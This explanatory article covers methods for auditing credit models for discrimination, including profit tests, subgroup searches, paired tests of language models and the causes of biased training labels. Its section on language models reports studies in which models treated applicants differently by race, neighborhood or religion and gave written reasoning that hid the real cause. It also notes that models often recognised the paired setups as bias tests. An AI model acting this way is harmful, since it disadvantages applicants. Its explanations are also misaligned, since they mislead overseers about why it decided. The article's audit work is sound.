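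The platform earned least on loans to Black borrowers, and less on loans to men than on loans to women. Black borrowers and men therefore got cheaper loans relative to their risk.

Coots and colleagues considered whether something other than mistaken risk estimates could explain the gap. A cautious lender may want higher returns on riskier loans, and this lender did. But its target returns were among the highest for Black borrowers and for men, who also failed to repay larger shares of what they borrowed, so caution should have made loans to these groups more profitable.

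The gaps could also have arisen because Black borrowers and men shopped around more and turned down expensive offers. Using applications from 2021 to 2023, Coots and colleagues estimated what the platform would have earned if every approved applicant had taken the loan they first requested. The same gaps appeared, although the estimate used data from people who took loans to predict returns from people who did not.

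The auditors then checked calibration within each group. Because the platform withheld its own scores, they trained a substitute model on the same features, without race or sex, and tested it on loans held out from training. The substitute clearly underestimated Black borrowers' risk and slightly overestimated women's.

The platform's own model probably made similar errors. The platform's interest rates should rise with its risk estimates, so borrowers paying the same rate should default about equally often. But at the same rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women less often than men. Outside auditors could run this check on most lenders, since it needs only interest rates, repayments and an estimate of each borrower's group.

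When Coots and colleagues added race and sex to their model, its predictions matched observed default rates in every group. The last two columns of the table show the changes they expect in approvals and prices if the platform used such a model. Black applicants would get fewer loans and pay more for them, so correcting the model's errors would widen the gap in approval rates between Black and White applicants.

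The model's AUC rose only from 0.665 to 0.667, a difference well within the margin of error. AUC measures how well a model ranks all borrowers together, so it can stay almost the same while a group's approval rate changes by three points. A lender that compared the two models by AUC alone would have had little reason to check approval rates by group.

The platform could not lawfully use the corrected model, because basing decisions on race or sex is disparate treatment even if it improves the predictions. Coots and colleagues argue that leaving the pricing gaps in place could also be illegal, as disparate impact, but they wrote before the CFPB removed the effects test from Regulation B. A lender could instead look for neutral features that account for the difference. It's not clear what those would be, though one suggested explanation is that people with similar finances differ in how much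 help they can get from family and friends when money is short.

The profit test can detect discrimination in pricing but not in approvals, because rejected applicants have no loans and so there is no profit to compare. If a lender rejected half of its Black applicants at random and charged the rest a fair price, its returns would be the same for every group.

### Finding the features behind a gap

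A lender that finds a gap will want to know which features produce it. Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2022), in *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*, offer a method that works with any model and most definitions of fairness. They begin with a chi-squared test, which compares the number of people in each category with the number we would expect if group membership made no difference:

χ² = sum of (observed − expected)² / expected

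To test equal opportunity, the auditor counts only applicants who are known to be good. In the first section's example, the lender approved 650 of 800 good applicants in group A and 420 of 700 in group B, or 71.3% overall. At that rate, we would expect 571 approvals in group A and 499 in group B. The chi-squared statistic, summed over approvals and rejections in both groups, is about 82. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so chance is not a plausible explanation for this gap. To test demographic parity, the auditor runs the same test on all applicants. To test calibration, the auditor compares repayment between groups within each band of scores.

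If the model fails the test, the auditor gives every applicant the same value for one feature, such as a loan length of 24 months, then reruns the unchanged model and repeats the test. The auditor does this for other values and then for other features. Hurlin and colleagues call a feature a "candidate variable" if fixing it at some value makes the gap statistically insignificant. Their Fairness Partial Dependence Plot shows the test result for each value.

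The tests were tried on German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 loans, 310 of them to women. Most of the models trained without sex as a feature passed. One decision tree passed, but another, trained after a small change to the range of settings the software searched, failed nearly all the tests. Both trees were trained using standard industry practice, so a lender could end up with either.

For the tree that failed, the method picked out six features: loan length, credit history, loan purpose, savings, the status of the applicant's bank account, and whether the applicant had a telephone. Treating everyone as having no telephone raised the p-value for demographic parity from 0.02 to 0.52 and lowered the AUC only slightly, from 0.839 to 0.833. (The p-value is the probability that chance would produce a gap at least this large.)

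Deleting a feature and retraining the tree worked less well. The tree still failed after Hurlin and colleagues removed credit history, purpose or savings, probably because other features contained much of the same information. Removing account status cut the AUC to 0.673.

The telephone result looks suspiciously good, because having a telephone had little association with either sex or default in this dataset. Some of the improvement may be luck, since Hurlin and colleagues trained and tested the tree on the same 1,000 loans and chose the best of many feature values. They later applied the method to a larger dataset with separate training and test samples, which is the better way to use it. With only 310 women, a p-value of 0.52 doesn't show that the gap is gone.

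A candidate variable is also not necessarily a mistake in the model. Account status, for example, helps predict default, and a lender may have good reason to use it even if it contributes to a gap. The method identifies features to investigate, but the lender still has to compare the model's predictions with repayments to find out whether the model overestimates women's risk.

### Paired tests and language models

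In a paired test, an auditor submits two applications that are identical except for the applicant's stated group, or a signal of it such as a name. Any consistent difference in the decisions must come from that change. An ordinary credit model that has no field for race or name always passes, even if it misjudges a group's risk. The model that Coots and colleagues audited probably misjudged risk in this way.

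Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are different because they can read a whole loan file, including the applicant's name and address. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (2024) used mortgage applications to test how such models respond to race, although Bowen, Stein and colleagues do not expect banks to let an off-the-shelf chatbot approve mortgages. They made six versions of each of 1,000 real applications, pairing a stated race, Black or White, with one of three credit scores. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for White applicants and suggested interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. The gaps were larger for applicants with low credit scores.

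All eight leading models that Bowen and colleagues tested in April 2024 suggested higher interest rates for Black applicants. When they indicated race through names instead of stating it, GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap shrank to 1.3 points and its interest rate gap to 0.10 points. In the original experiment, telling the model to "use no bias" eliminated the approval gap and reduced the interest rate gap from 0.35 points to 0.14.

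Bowen and colleagues also found that, in a sample of real mortgages from 2022, Black and White borrowers fell behind on payments at similar rates. This suggests that differences in risk did not justify the models' higher charges for Black borrowers. But lenders had approved all of these loans, so this comparison has the same weakness as any other comparison of average default rates.

More recent models respond much less to names. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on hiring, lending and medical triage. For lending, they put 40 names on each of 12 invented credit files and asked the models to rate, approve or rank the files. None of their 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after they corrected for multiple testing. In lending, files with Black names scored 0.045 points higher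 on a five-point scale than those with White names.

This is good evidence against large gaps in ratings by name, at least on these files. The evidence is weaker for rankings, because the study could reliably detect only lending gaps of about 0.13 places or more. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models four identical files under different names and later asked what the request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They almost never did so when the files varied in quality or were shown one at a time, so the main results come from those formats.

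*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) found small group effects in hiring, where the names that suggested White men scored lowest, but no consistent ones in lending. It also reports a statistical mistake in an earlier draft, which compared the spread of scores across six groups with the difference between two runs on the same file. With random scores, the gap between the highest and lowest of six tends to be about 2.25 times the gap between two. The draft had treated a ratio of 2.4 as a substantial disparity, when nearly all of it was noise.

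Some gaps favor minority applicants. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, mostly from 2025, on 2,500 synthetic loan applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when the application linked them to a minority religion. When this changed the decision, the model's written reasoning mentioned religion only 12% of the time. The reasoning might instead describe the same level of debt as too high in one version and acceptable in the other. Reading a model's explanations is therefore a poor substitute for a paired test.

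A model can make equal decisions across racial groups and still contain information about race. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) found no approval gap between Black and White names in 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications given to Google's Gemma 3, but strengthening the racial signal inside the model reversed many of its decisions.

Other signals can produce large gaps even when names do not. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) took 8,373 applications from neighborhoods with large minority populations and made a second version of each with the income level and minority share of a mostly White neighborhood in the same metropolitan area. Three of the four models denied the original version significantly more often. The largest gap was 20.6 percentage points, for Hispanic neighborhoods in New York, where Llama 3.1 denied 54.7% of the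 originals and 34.0% of the altered versions.

The study tested small, older open models on applications that real lenders had all denied, so the size of the gap may not carry over to newer models or typical applicants. Instructions to avoid bias, which had worked for Bowen and colleagues, did not reliably reduce the gaps here and sometimes increased them. Even when a model denied both versions of an application, it usually gave more reasons for denying the one from the minority neighborhood. A longer list may lead an applicant to think they have more to fix before applying again.

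Lenders are more likely to use language models to check documents than to make the final decision, and a test of approvals can miss bias in those checks. Columbia DAPLab's *MortarBench* (2026), which evaluates recent models on mortgage paperwork, includes a question about which bank deposits "could be of foreign origin". The models flagged 77% of the deposits linked to non-English names and 13% of those linked to English names. If a lender asks for extra proof of every flagged deposit, some applicants will have to provide much more paperwork because of their names.

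## Searching for rejected subgroups that nobody named in advance

All the tests so far compare groups that an auditor chose beforehand. A lender can pass them all and still reject most applicants in a narrower group. Suppose 10,000 people apply to a lender that approves 70% of them.

| Applicants | Number | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 who rent | 500 | 200 | 40% |
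| Other women under 30 | 1,000 | 750 | 75% |
| Men under 30 | 1,500 | 1,150 | 77% |
| Women aged 30 and over | 3,500 | 2,550 | 73% |
| Men aged 30 and over | 3,500 | 2,350 | 67% |

The lender approves exactly 70% of women, men, people under 30 and older people, so the adverse impact ratio is 1 for both sex and age. Young women who rent make up only a tenth of the women and a sixth of the young applicants, and slightly higher approval rates among the rest of each group offset their rejections.

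*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives an extreme example. A model that accepts only Black men and White women accepts half of each race and half of each sex, but no Black women. An auditor could check any such combination by hand, but would first have to think of it.

### One search, step by step

*Looking for Trouble*, by Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis, introduces DivExplorer, a tool that checks every combination of attributes shared by enough applicants. It needs only the applicants' attributes and the model's decisions, plus repayment records if the auditor wants to count the model's mistakes.

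The auditor first divides numerical features such as age and income into ranges. Using narrow ranges does not average out an unusual rejection rate, because if an age band has one, at least one of the narrower bands inside it has a rate at least as far from the average.

Next, the auditor counts either all rejections, to find high rejection rates, or only rejections among people who repaid, to find failures of equal opportunity. A subgroup's score, called divergence, is its rate minus the rate for all applicants. Young women who rent have a rejection rate of 60%, compared with 30% overall, so their divergence is 30 percentage points.

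The auditor also sets a minimum subgroup size, such as 1% of applicants. This makes the search much faster, because a subgroup can't be larger than any broader group that contains it. If women under 30 who rent make up less than 1% of applicants, the search can skip every narrower group among them, such as those who also have a car loan.

DivExplorer divides each remaining subgroup's divergence by its standard error. The result for young women who rent is about 13, far above the usual benchmark of 2.

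The list will still contain many near-duplicates. If young women who rent their homes and own a telephone are rejected 61% of the time, owning a telephone adds only one point to the rejection rate. The auditor can tell DivExplorer to drop any subgroup in which some condition adds so little. On a census dataset, a threshold of five points cut the list from 4,534 subgroups to 40.

The auditor gets a ranked list of subgroups with each one's size, divergence and test statistic. DivExplorer also splits a subgroup's divergence among the conditions that define it, by averaging how much each condition adds across every possible order of combining them.

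### How the choice of score changes the result

Other tools search the same combinations but rank them differently. Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, combine error and size in a single score:

score = α × (subgroup's average error ÷ overall average error − 1) − (1 − α) × (all applicants ÷ subgroup's size − 1)

The weight α sets how much a subgroup's errors count relative to its size, and SliceLine returns only subgroups that score above zero. It skips any branch of the search whose best possible score is too low, so it is guaranteed to find the highest-scoring subgroups without checking every subgroup.

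If we count each rejection as an error, young women who rent have twice the average error and make up a twentieth of the applicants. Their score is α × 1 − (1 − α) × 19, which is positive only if α is above 0.95. With equal weights (α = 0.5), no subgroup can score above zero, because a subgroup with a positive score would have to contain more errors than the whole dataset. An auditor concerned about small groups therefore has to set α very close to 1.

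Slice Finder, an earlier tool from *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018), favors subgroups that can be described with few attributes. Once it finds a subgroup on which the model does badly enough, it doesn't search for smaller subgroups within it. Pastor and colleagues tried it on artificial data in which the errors occurred only when three attributes had the same value. With its default settings, Slice Finder returned six pairs of attribute values and missed both of the three-way combinations that caused the errors. A stricter threshold fixed this. A lender that relied on the default might conclude that its model fails young women in general, when the problem affects only those who rent.

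Kearns and colleagues instead multiply a subgroup's gap by its share of the population. Young women who rent score 5% × 30 points, or 1.5 points, the same as a group with half the applicants and a 3-point gap. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, argue that this protects small groups too little. On two standard datasets, they found that no single threshold for this score separated the statistically significant gaps from the rest.

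Kearns and colleagues also showed that auditing many overlapping groups is essentially a prediction problem. If a simple rule based on protected attributes predicts the lender's decisions better than chance, it picks out a group that the lender treats unusually. No known method solves this problem quickly for every dataset, but ordinary regression worked well enough for them to audit groups defined by 18 attributes in a crime dataset. The auditor has to limit which groups count, because otherwise any imperfect model is unfair to the group of everyone it got wrong.

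### Searches that miss the group

A size limit can hide a large gap in denial rates. In *Auditing Discriminatory Patterns in Mortgage Lending Through Association Rules and Fair Binning*, Rathod, Chande and Nagda (2026) searched 103,481 real mortgage applications from the Chicago area for combinations of attributes that predicted denial. Lenders had denied 38.6% of Black applicants and 20.9% of White applicants, but the search returned only three rules, all of which were about high debt-to-income ratios and none of which mentioned race.

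The search considered only patterns that covered at least 10% of all applications, and it counted the denial as part of the pattern. Black applicants were 15.6% of the total, but denied Black applicants were only about 6%, so no rule linking Black applicants to denial could have qualified. DivExplorer applies its limit to the subgroup alone, so Black applicants would have met a 10% minimum. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) avoids the problem by searching separately within each demographic group.

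Rathod and colleagues sorted applicants into five clusters by income, loan amount, debt-to-income ratio and loan size relative to the home's value, and the racial gap reappeared. In one cluster, lenders denied 44.8% of Black applicants and 20.3% of White applicants. But the public data has no credit scores, so the gap doesn't show that lenders treated equally creditworthy people differently.

Wrong labels can also cause a search for errors to miss a group. Pastor and colleagues corrupted the training labels of one subgroup in a dataset of criminal defendants, trained a model on them, and asked 35 students to identify where it made errors. Of those who saw DivExplorer's results, 89% named the subgroup at least partly, compared with 20% of those who saw only examples of the model's right and wrong predictions. The difference is large, though each group of students had only about nine people.

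However, the students' information came from test data with correct labels. If a lender's test data has wrong labels, a search for errors can miss the problem, and so can an outcome test. A search for high rejection rates would still find the group, because it doesn't use repayment labels.

### False alarms

Searching thousands of subgroups produces many gaps by chance. With 20 yes-or-no attributes, there are 20 × 2 = 40 subgroups with one condition, 190 × 4 = 760 with two, and 1,140 × 8 = 9,120 with three, or 9,920 in all. Even if the lender treated them all alike, about 500 would show a statistically significant gap at the 5% level. Chung and colleagues point out that even eight independent tests carry a 34% chance of at least one false alarm.

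The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. Each subgroup's gap then has to be significant at the 0.0005% level, which requires about 4.6 standard errors instead of 2. The gap for young women who rent passes easily, but the correction would miss many moderate gaps in small groups.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 5% × 1/9,920, the second with 5% × 2/9,920, and so on. It flags every subgroup up to the last one that falls below its limit. On average, no more than about 5% of the flagged subgroups should be false alarms. Because the subgroups overlap, their test results are related, and the method's guarantee does not cover every kind of relationship. The Benjamini–Yekutieli version covers them all, but its limits are about ten times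 stricter here.

Sagadeeva and Boehm argue that false discoveries are unlikely in practice, because SliceLine returns a short list of fairly large subgroups and people inspect them. That is too optimistic, since the list contains the most extreme results out of thousands. If each subgroup had 500 people and the true rejection rate was 30% everywhere, the highest observed rate among 9,920 subgroups could easily be 7 or 8 points above average by chance, and someone inspecting the list could probably think of a reason for it.

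A better safeguard is to search one part of the data and test the results on another. *SubROC* (Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues, 2025) divides each dataset into four equal parts, one each for training the model, searching for subgroups, testing significance and evaluating the results. If the search produces ten candidates, the auditor only has to correct for ten tests on the new data instead of 9,920. SubROC looks for subgroups with a low AUC, so it can miss a subgroup if the model overestimates every member's risk by the same amount, because this doesn't change their ranking within the subgroup.

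Some groups are too small for any test to detect a disadvantage. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that if a model rejects 30% of all applicants, a group of ten needs at least six rejections to show a significant disadvantage. If the model rejects 90%, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected. These figures are for a single test, before any correction for multiple tests.

This limits what researchers can learn from the public credit datasets. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) divides German Credit, the dataset of 1,000 loans that Hurlin and colleagues used, into 32 subgroups averaging 16 people each in the training half. Almost none of the gaps were statistically significant. The larger Taiwan Credit dataset gave 285 subgroups averaging 53 people, but only about 12 in each had the outcome needed to measure equal opportunity. Finding no significant gaps in subgroups this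 small is weak evidence that a model is fair.

Trying to close every apparent gap can also make predictions worse. When *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* trained models on German Credit with a strong penalty for all gaps, the average prediction error, measured by log loss, rose from about 0.53 to 0.69, which is no better than giving every applicant a 50% chance of default. When the penalty mostly excluded gaps small enough to be due to chance, the error stayed at about 0.53, but such a penalty would also exclude a real gap in a group too small to test.

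### What to check before blaming the labels

If the gap for young women who rent also appears in the held-out data, wrong labels could explain it, but so could several faults that correcting labels would not fix. Most of those faults are quicker to check, so the lender should first make sure that the model received the right information and actually made the decisions.

| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to this cause |
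|---|---|---|
| Wrong inputs, or a fault in joining databases | Compare the values the model received with application forms and credit bureau reports | The values differ, and correcting them gets many applicants approved by the same model |
| Coding of missing values | Compare how often each field is blank, then rescore applicants with plausible values filled in | The original records are also blank, and filling them in changes many decisions |
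| A fixed rejection rule outside the model | Compare each rejected applicant's score with the cutoff | Many of their scores passed |
| The cutoff | Apply the previous cutoff to the current scores | The gap mostly disappears |
| A change in who applies | Run last year's applicants through the current model and cutoff | Last year's young women who rent get approved at their old rate |
| Too few training examples | Retrain after cutting a similar, well-predicted group to the same size | Predictions for that group become about as poor |
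| Wrong labels | Check samples of recorded defaults and repayments against payment histories, in this subgroup and others | The subgroup has more errors, or more repaid loans recorded as defaults |

Errors in joining records can easily affect one group more than others. If a lender matches applicants to credit reports by surname and address, the match will fail more often for people who have recently married or moved. The model then receives an empty credit history for someone who has repaid loans for years. The training label may be correct, but it is attached to the wrong features.

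Missing values in the Chicago mortgage data can mislead an auditor. Some missing financial values are stored as the words "NA" and "Exempt", which Rathod and colleagues had to convert before doing any calculations. The data gives interest rates only for loans that lenders made, so they left that field out, since requiring it would have dropped every denied application. They dropped 3.8% of records because of other missing values and checked that the overall denial rate barely changed, from 23.9% to 23.5%. A lender should repeat that check within each subgroup, because the overall rate can stay stable even when a small group's rate changes a lot.

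A fixed rule is easy to overlook because it isn't part of the model. For example, a lender might reject anyone who has lived at their address for less than a year, which would affect renters more than homeowners. Retraining the model on better labels would not change those rejections.

If the cutoff or a change in applicants explains the gap, the scores may still be accurate and the subgroup may really be riskier. The lender should then check this by comparing predicted and observed default rates for borrowers near the cutoff.

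Too few examples and wrong labels are the hardest causes to tell apart, because both can make the model overestimate a subgroup's risk. Retraining the model on random samples of the data helps. If the subgroup's risk scores vary widely between samples, the model probably has too few examples. If the scores are consistently too high, the labels may be wrong, or the data may lack a feature that would distinguish these applicants from riskier ones. Only the payment histories can show whether the labels are wrong. The lender has to check other borrowers' histories too, because an error rate of 8% among young women who rent suggests label bias only if the rate elsewhere is lower or the errors there do less harm.

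## How training labels in credit data come to be wrong or biased

When a lender checks its training labels against payment histories, it can find some kinds of bad label but not others.

| What happened | Training label | Can payment histories reveal the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| The lender let a borrower pause payments, then recorded the pause as missed payments | Defaulted | Yes |
| A borrower fell 90 days behind, then repaid everything with interest | Defaulted | Only if the lender looks past the date on which it fixed the label |
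| A loan officer turned down someone who would have repaid | Denied | No, because there were no payments |
| An employer fired a borrower because of race, and the borrower stopped paying | Defaulted | No, because the label is correct |

### Recording mistakes

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the auto lender American Honda Finance let borrowers defer payments and promised to keep reporting them as current. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025), it reported them as delinquent instead. The CFPB ordered the company to pay $12.8 million for this and other reporting failures, which affected the credit reports of 300,000 people.

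If a company trains a scoring model on credit bureau records, a delinquency wrongly recorded for a borrower becomes a wrong label, which trains the model to predict default for similar people. If the borrower later applies for another loan, the same entry becomes a wrong input feature, which is a separate problem.

Recording mistakes can bias labels unintentionally. For example, if women deferred payments more often than men, software that mishandled every deferral in the same way would still record more false defaults for women.

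### A definition of default that misses what the lender wants

A label can follow the lender's definition exactly and still be wrong about whether a loan was worth making. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, describes a similar problem in medicine. A widely used algorithm meant to find the patients with the greatest needs measured need by the cost of their care, and so favored White patients over Black patients. Correcting errors in the cost records would not have fixed this bias.

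Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, found a comparable mismatch at a British lender that makes small loans at annual interest rates of around 600%. The lender earned most of its profit from customers who kept borrowing for a year or two, but it paid its examiners a bonus that rose with the number of loans they made and fell with the number of defaults in the first few months.

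The lender's branches assigned applicants to examiners by rotation, so strict and lenient examiners saw similar people. Suppose a strict examiner approves 60 of every 100 applicants, a lenient one approves 70, and the lender earns £2,000 more from the lenient examiner's 100. The ten extra loans go to people near the cutoff and earn the lender an average of £200 each. Both examiners approve very safe applicants, so those applicants don't distort this comparison as they distort average default rates.

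Dobbie and colleagues applied this reasoning to 45,507 first-time applications handled by 254 examiners. Near the cutoff, immigrants earned the lender £570 more than native-born applicants, and older applicants earned it £347 more than younger ones. Men and women were about equally profitable. The examiners were therefore turning away immigrants and older people who would have been more profitable than some of the applicants they approved.

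When Dobbie and colleagues repeated the test using early defaults, which affected the examiners' bonuses, the bias disappeared. The examiners were following the incentive the lender had set, and immigrants and older applicants were more likely to default early than other applicants who were equally profitable in the long run.

A model trained to predict early default would probably make the same mistake. Dobbie and colleagues estimate that a model trained to predict long-run profit would raise the lender's profit per applicant by more than 21% and eliminate the bias. To get this result, the lender would have to change the outcome the model predicts. Correcting individual records would not produce it, because the early defaults really happened.

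Long-run profit is a questionable label too. At 600% interest, some of the most profitable customers may be people who can't afford to stop borrowing, so approving more of them doesn't clearly benefit them.

### Past approvals used as labels

Some models learn from past approvals and denials instead of repayments. *ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet et al., 2025) gives an example in which bias causes a lender to reject 10% of the people in a poor neighborhood who could repay. Each of those rejections is a label error if the lender wants to know who will repay. A model that accurately predicted the lender's decisions would give a creditworthy person from that neighborhood a 90% chance of approval, compared with 100% for an equally creditworthy person elsewhere.

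The 2025 settlement between Massachusetts and the student lender Earnest partly concerned such a model. According to *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025), Earnest allegedly trained its models on "arbitrary, discretionary human decisions". The settlement itself, *Assurance of Discontinuance* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office), shows that this phrase covers two practices.

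Earnest used a scorecard for its refinancing loans, and people had chosen its variables and weights. The attorney general alleged that Earnest had no firm procedures for deciding whether those variables would predict repayment, which is a complaint about features rather than labels. Earnest launched new student loans in 2019, and the attorney general alleged that it designed a model for them at least partly to replicate its earlier decisions on refinancing applications. Only this model seems to have used past decisions as labels.

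According to the attorney general, those decisions were erratic. Until 2018, underwriters could in practice override the scorecard's recommendations without the senior approval that written policy required. They had a five-page list of factors to consider but no written policy on how to weigh them. An underwriter could, for example, offer better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm. Some applicants with similar finances got different results, and staff discussed individual underwriters' biases in internal messages.

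Earnest denied the allegations, and no court ruled on them. The settlement gives no estimate of how many applicants the student loan model wrongly rejected. It requires Earnest to make sure its models don't replicate an old rule that automatically rejected noncitizens without a green card. A model trained on past decisions could otherwise keep applying such a rule after the lender abolished it.

### Correct labels that reflect injustice

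If an employer fires someone because of their race and they then default on a loan, the "default" label is accurate. A model trained on many such records may correctly predict more defaults among people in the same position. If the lender changed these labels to "repaid", the model would underestimate the risk, and the lender would make more loans that people could not repay. Changing the labels would therefore be a poor way to help these borrowers, even if society owes them a remedy.

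Researchers define label bias differently. Adriaensen and colleagues treat "historical bias" as separate from label bias. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, use the term more broadly and attribute label bias to "structural societal differences". They acknowledge that biased data may be impossible to distinguish from data that accurately records differences between groups.

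If a lender overcharges one group, the higher payments may cause extra defaults. The labels for those defaults are correct, but they overstate how risky the same borrowers would be at a fair price.

### How wrong labels turn into rejections

Suppose 300 women and 700 men had similar finances when they applied for loans, and 90% of each group repaid. The lender's records wrongly list 54 of the 270 women who repaid as having defaulted. The recorded repayment rate is therefore 72% for women (216 of 300) but still 90% for men.

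The lender trains a model on these records and uses it to score 1,000 new applicants just like those in the records, with a cutoff at an 80% chance of repayment. The result depends on what the model can learn about each applicant's sex.

| Features available to the model | Predicted chance of repayment | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, or features that fully reveal it | 72% for women, 90% for men | Rejects all 300 women |
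| A store card held by 80% of women and 10% of men | 76% for cardholders, 88% for others | Rejects 240 women and 70 men |
| Nothing related to sex | 85% for everyone | Approves everyone |

If the model can't distinguish women from men, it spreads the 54 false defaults across all 1,000 people and predicts that each has a 846 / 1,000, or about 85%, chance of repaying. The errors lower everyone's score but don't change any decisions.

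When the store card is a feature, the model rejects 310 people, 279 of whom would have repaid, even though holding the card is unrelated to repayment. This can happen even if the lender never recorded anyone's sex. The errors in women's records also cause the model to reject the men who hold the card.

If a share f of women's repayments are mislabeled, a model that can identify women predicts a repayment rate of 90% × (1 − f) for them, which falls below the cutoff once f exceeds about 11%. If the model can't identify women, it predicts 90% × (1 − 0.3f) for everyone, and f would have to exceed about 37% before the model rejected anyone.

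### Why the lender's own tests miss the fault

Lenders usually test a model on past loans that they held out of training. If those loans come from the same records, a fifth of the women's repayments in the test data will also appear as defaults. The faulty model's prediction that 72% of women will repay then matches the rate in the test data, so the model looks perfectly calibrated even though the true rate is 90%.

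A lender that fixed the training labels but not the test labels would probably reject the better model. The table compares the two predictions for women using log loss (lower is better).

| Prediction for women | Log loss on recorded labels | Log loss on true outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 72% (faulty model) | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| 90% (corrected model) | 0.72 | 0.33 |

More data from the same source will not help determine how many labels are wrong. A recorded repayment rate of 72% could come from a group in which 90% repaid but a fifth of those repayments were mislabelled, or from one in which 72% repaid and every label is right. Adriaensen and colleagues run into this problem when they try to estimate label errors and train a model at the same time, so they set the error rates from outside knowledge or from a small sample that has both biased and correct labels.

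A lender can build such a sample by checking payment histories, and the sample should include plenty of recorded defaults. In the example, 54 of the 84 women recorded as defaulters actually repaid. If the lender checked 20 of these women's files at random, it would expect to find about 13 repaid loans. If it did the same for men recorded as defaulters, it would find none.

### Errors that affect every group equally

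Suppose instead that a random 10% of all labels are wrong, in both directions and in every group. A group of similar borrowers with a true repayment rate of p will then have a recorded rate of

0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

A true rate of 95% becomes 86%, 90% becomes 82%, and 20% becomes 26%. The errors move the scores toward the middle, but safer borrowers still score higher than riskier ones. A lender that approves the top 70% of applicants would therefore make the same decisions as before if it had enough data.

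With these random label errors, an applicant needs a true chance of repaying of at least 87.5% to score 80%. A lender with a fixed cutoff of 80% therefore rejects applicants whose true chance is between 80% and 87.5%, whom it would have approved without the errors. If one group has more people in that range, it loses more approvals, even though the error rate is the same for everyone. Random errors also make estimates less reliable, which matters most for small groups.

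### Experiments with deliberately flipped labels

Ceccon and colleagues tested the effect of label bias by adding it to existing datasets. They changed a growing share of one group's favorable labels to unfavorable ones in the training and validation data, but left the test data unchanged. They removed the group attribute from the features and repeated each experiment ten times.

The table shows some of their results for logistic regression, and for a neural network on the chest X-rays. The gaps are equal-opportunity gaps, counting a favorable prediction as an approval and a favorable label as a repayment. The second column gives the AUC for predicting group membership from the remaining features.

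| Dataset and attribute | AUC for predicting the group | Gap with no labels flipped | 20% flipped | 80% flipped | 100% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income), sex | 0.93 | 8 points | 21 | 52 | 55 |
| Chest X-rays, sex | 1.00 | 1 point | 9 | 40 | 48 |
| German Credit, age | 0.79 | 7 points | 10 | 22 | 25 |
| COMPAS (reoffending), race | 0.69 | 17 points | 21 | 21 | 15 |
| Folktables (employment), race | 0.68 | 5 points | 5 | 8 | 9 |

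The gaps grew most when the other features revealed a person's group, as in the store card example. When they did not, the model also became less favorable to the group whose labels were correct, which kept the gap smaller. When Ceccon and colleagues removed the features most closely related to sex from the Adult data, flipping labels had less effect.

The results for German Credit are imprecise because the tests included few younger borrowers. Ceccon and colleagues compared borrowers aged 25 or under with older ones, using a tenth of the 1,000 loans as test data. Each test included only about 19 younger borrowers, of whom about 11 had repaid. The increase from 7 to 25 points was statistically significant, but the smaller increases were not. The result for 20% is the most relevant to lending, since almost any lender would notice if it had recorded most of a group's repayments as defaults.

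Ceccon and colleagues also tried leaving the disadvantaged group out of the training data. When the labels were correct, this usually had little effect on the gap. When a fifth of the group's favorable labels were wrong, leaving the group out produced a smaller gap than including it in six of eight comparisons. They conclude that adding data from a disadvantaged group can do harm if nobody checks the labels. This is plausible because a model trained without the women's false defaults would not learn from them to score women lower. But most of the differences were smaller than the variation between runs, so the experiment only weakly supports the conclusion.

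Ceccon and colleagues also propose a warning sign that doesn't require correct labels. Wrong labels make it harder to separate a group's good outcomes from its bad ones, so the researchers compare how well a model does this within each group and between groups. On nearly every dataset, their measure rose with the share of flipped labels. However, thin credit files can also make a group's outcomes harder to separate, and the researchers do not say how large a difference should cause concern.

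The flips were random, but real mistakes may cluster in certain branches or products, where a model can learn them more easily. The experiments also treat the original labels as correct, which is doubtful for some datasets. In COMPAS, for example, the labels record new arrests rather than new offenses, and *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) notes that policing practices affect who gets arrested.

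### The German Credit dataset

Many experiments on credit models use the German Credit dataset. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* found 35 articles on fairness that used it, more than any other dataset except Adult and COMPAS. Researchers still use German Credit, for example in *Representation Fidelity* (2026), which checks whether the data used in a decision matches how applicants describe themselves.

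The loans come from a bank in southern Germany between 1973 and 1975. The data covers only people who got loans. Bad loans were deliberately oversampled and make up 300 of the 1,000, a far larger share than the bank normally had. A default probability estimated from this data would therefore be too high for the bank's actual borrowers, and even less reliable for people applying today.

The best-known version also has the wrong codes for several features. Its documentation reverses the codes for foreign workers, so fewer than 5% of the borrowers appear to be German. This doesn't affect a model's predictions, but it would reverse the meaning of any explanation that mentioned foreign workers.

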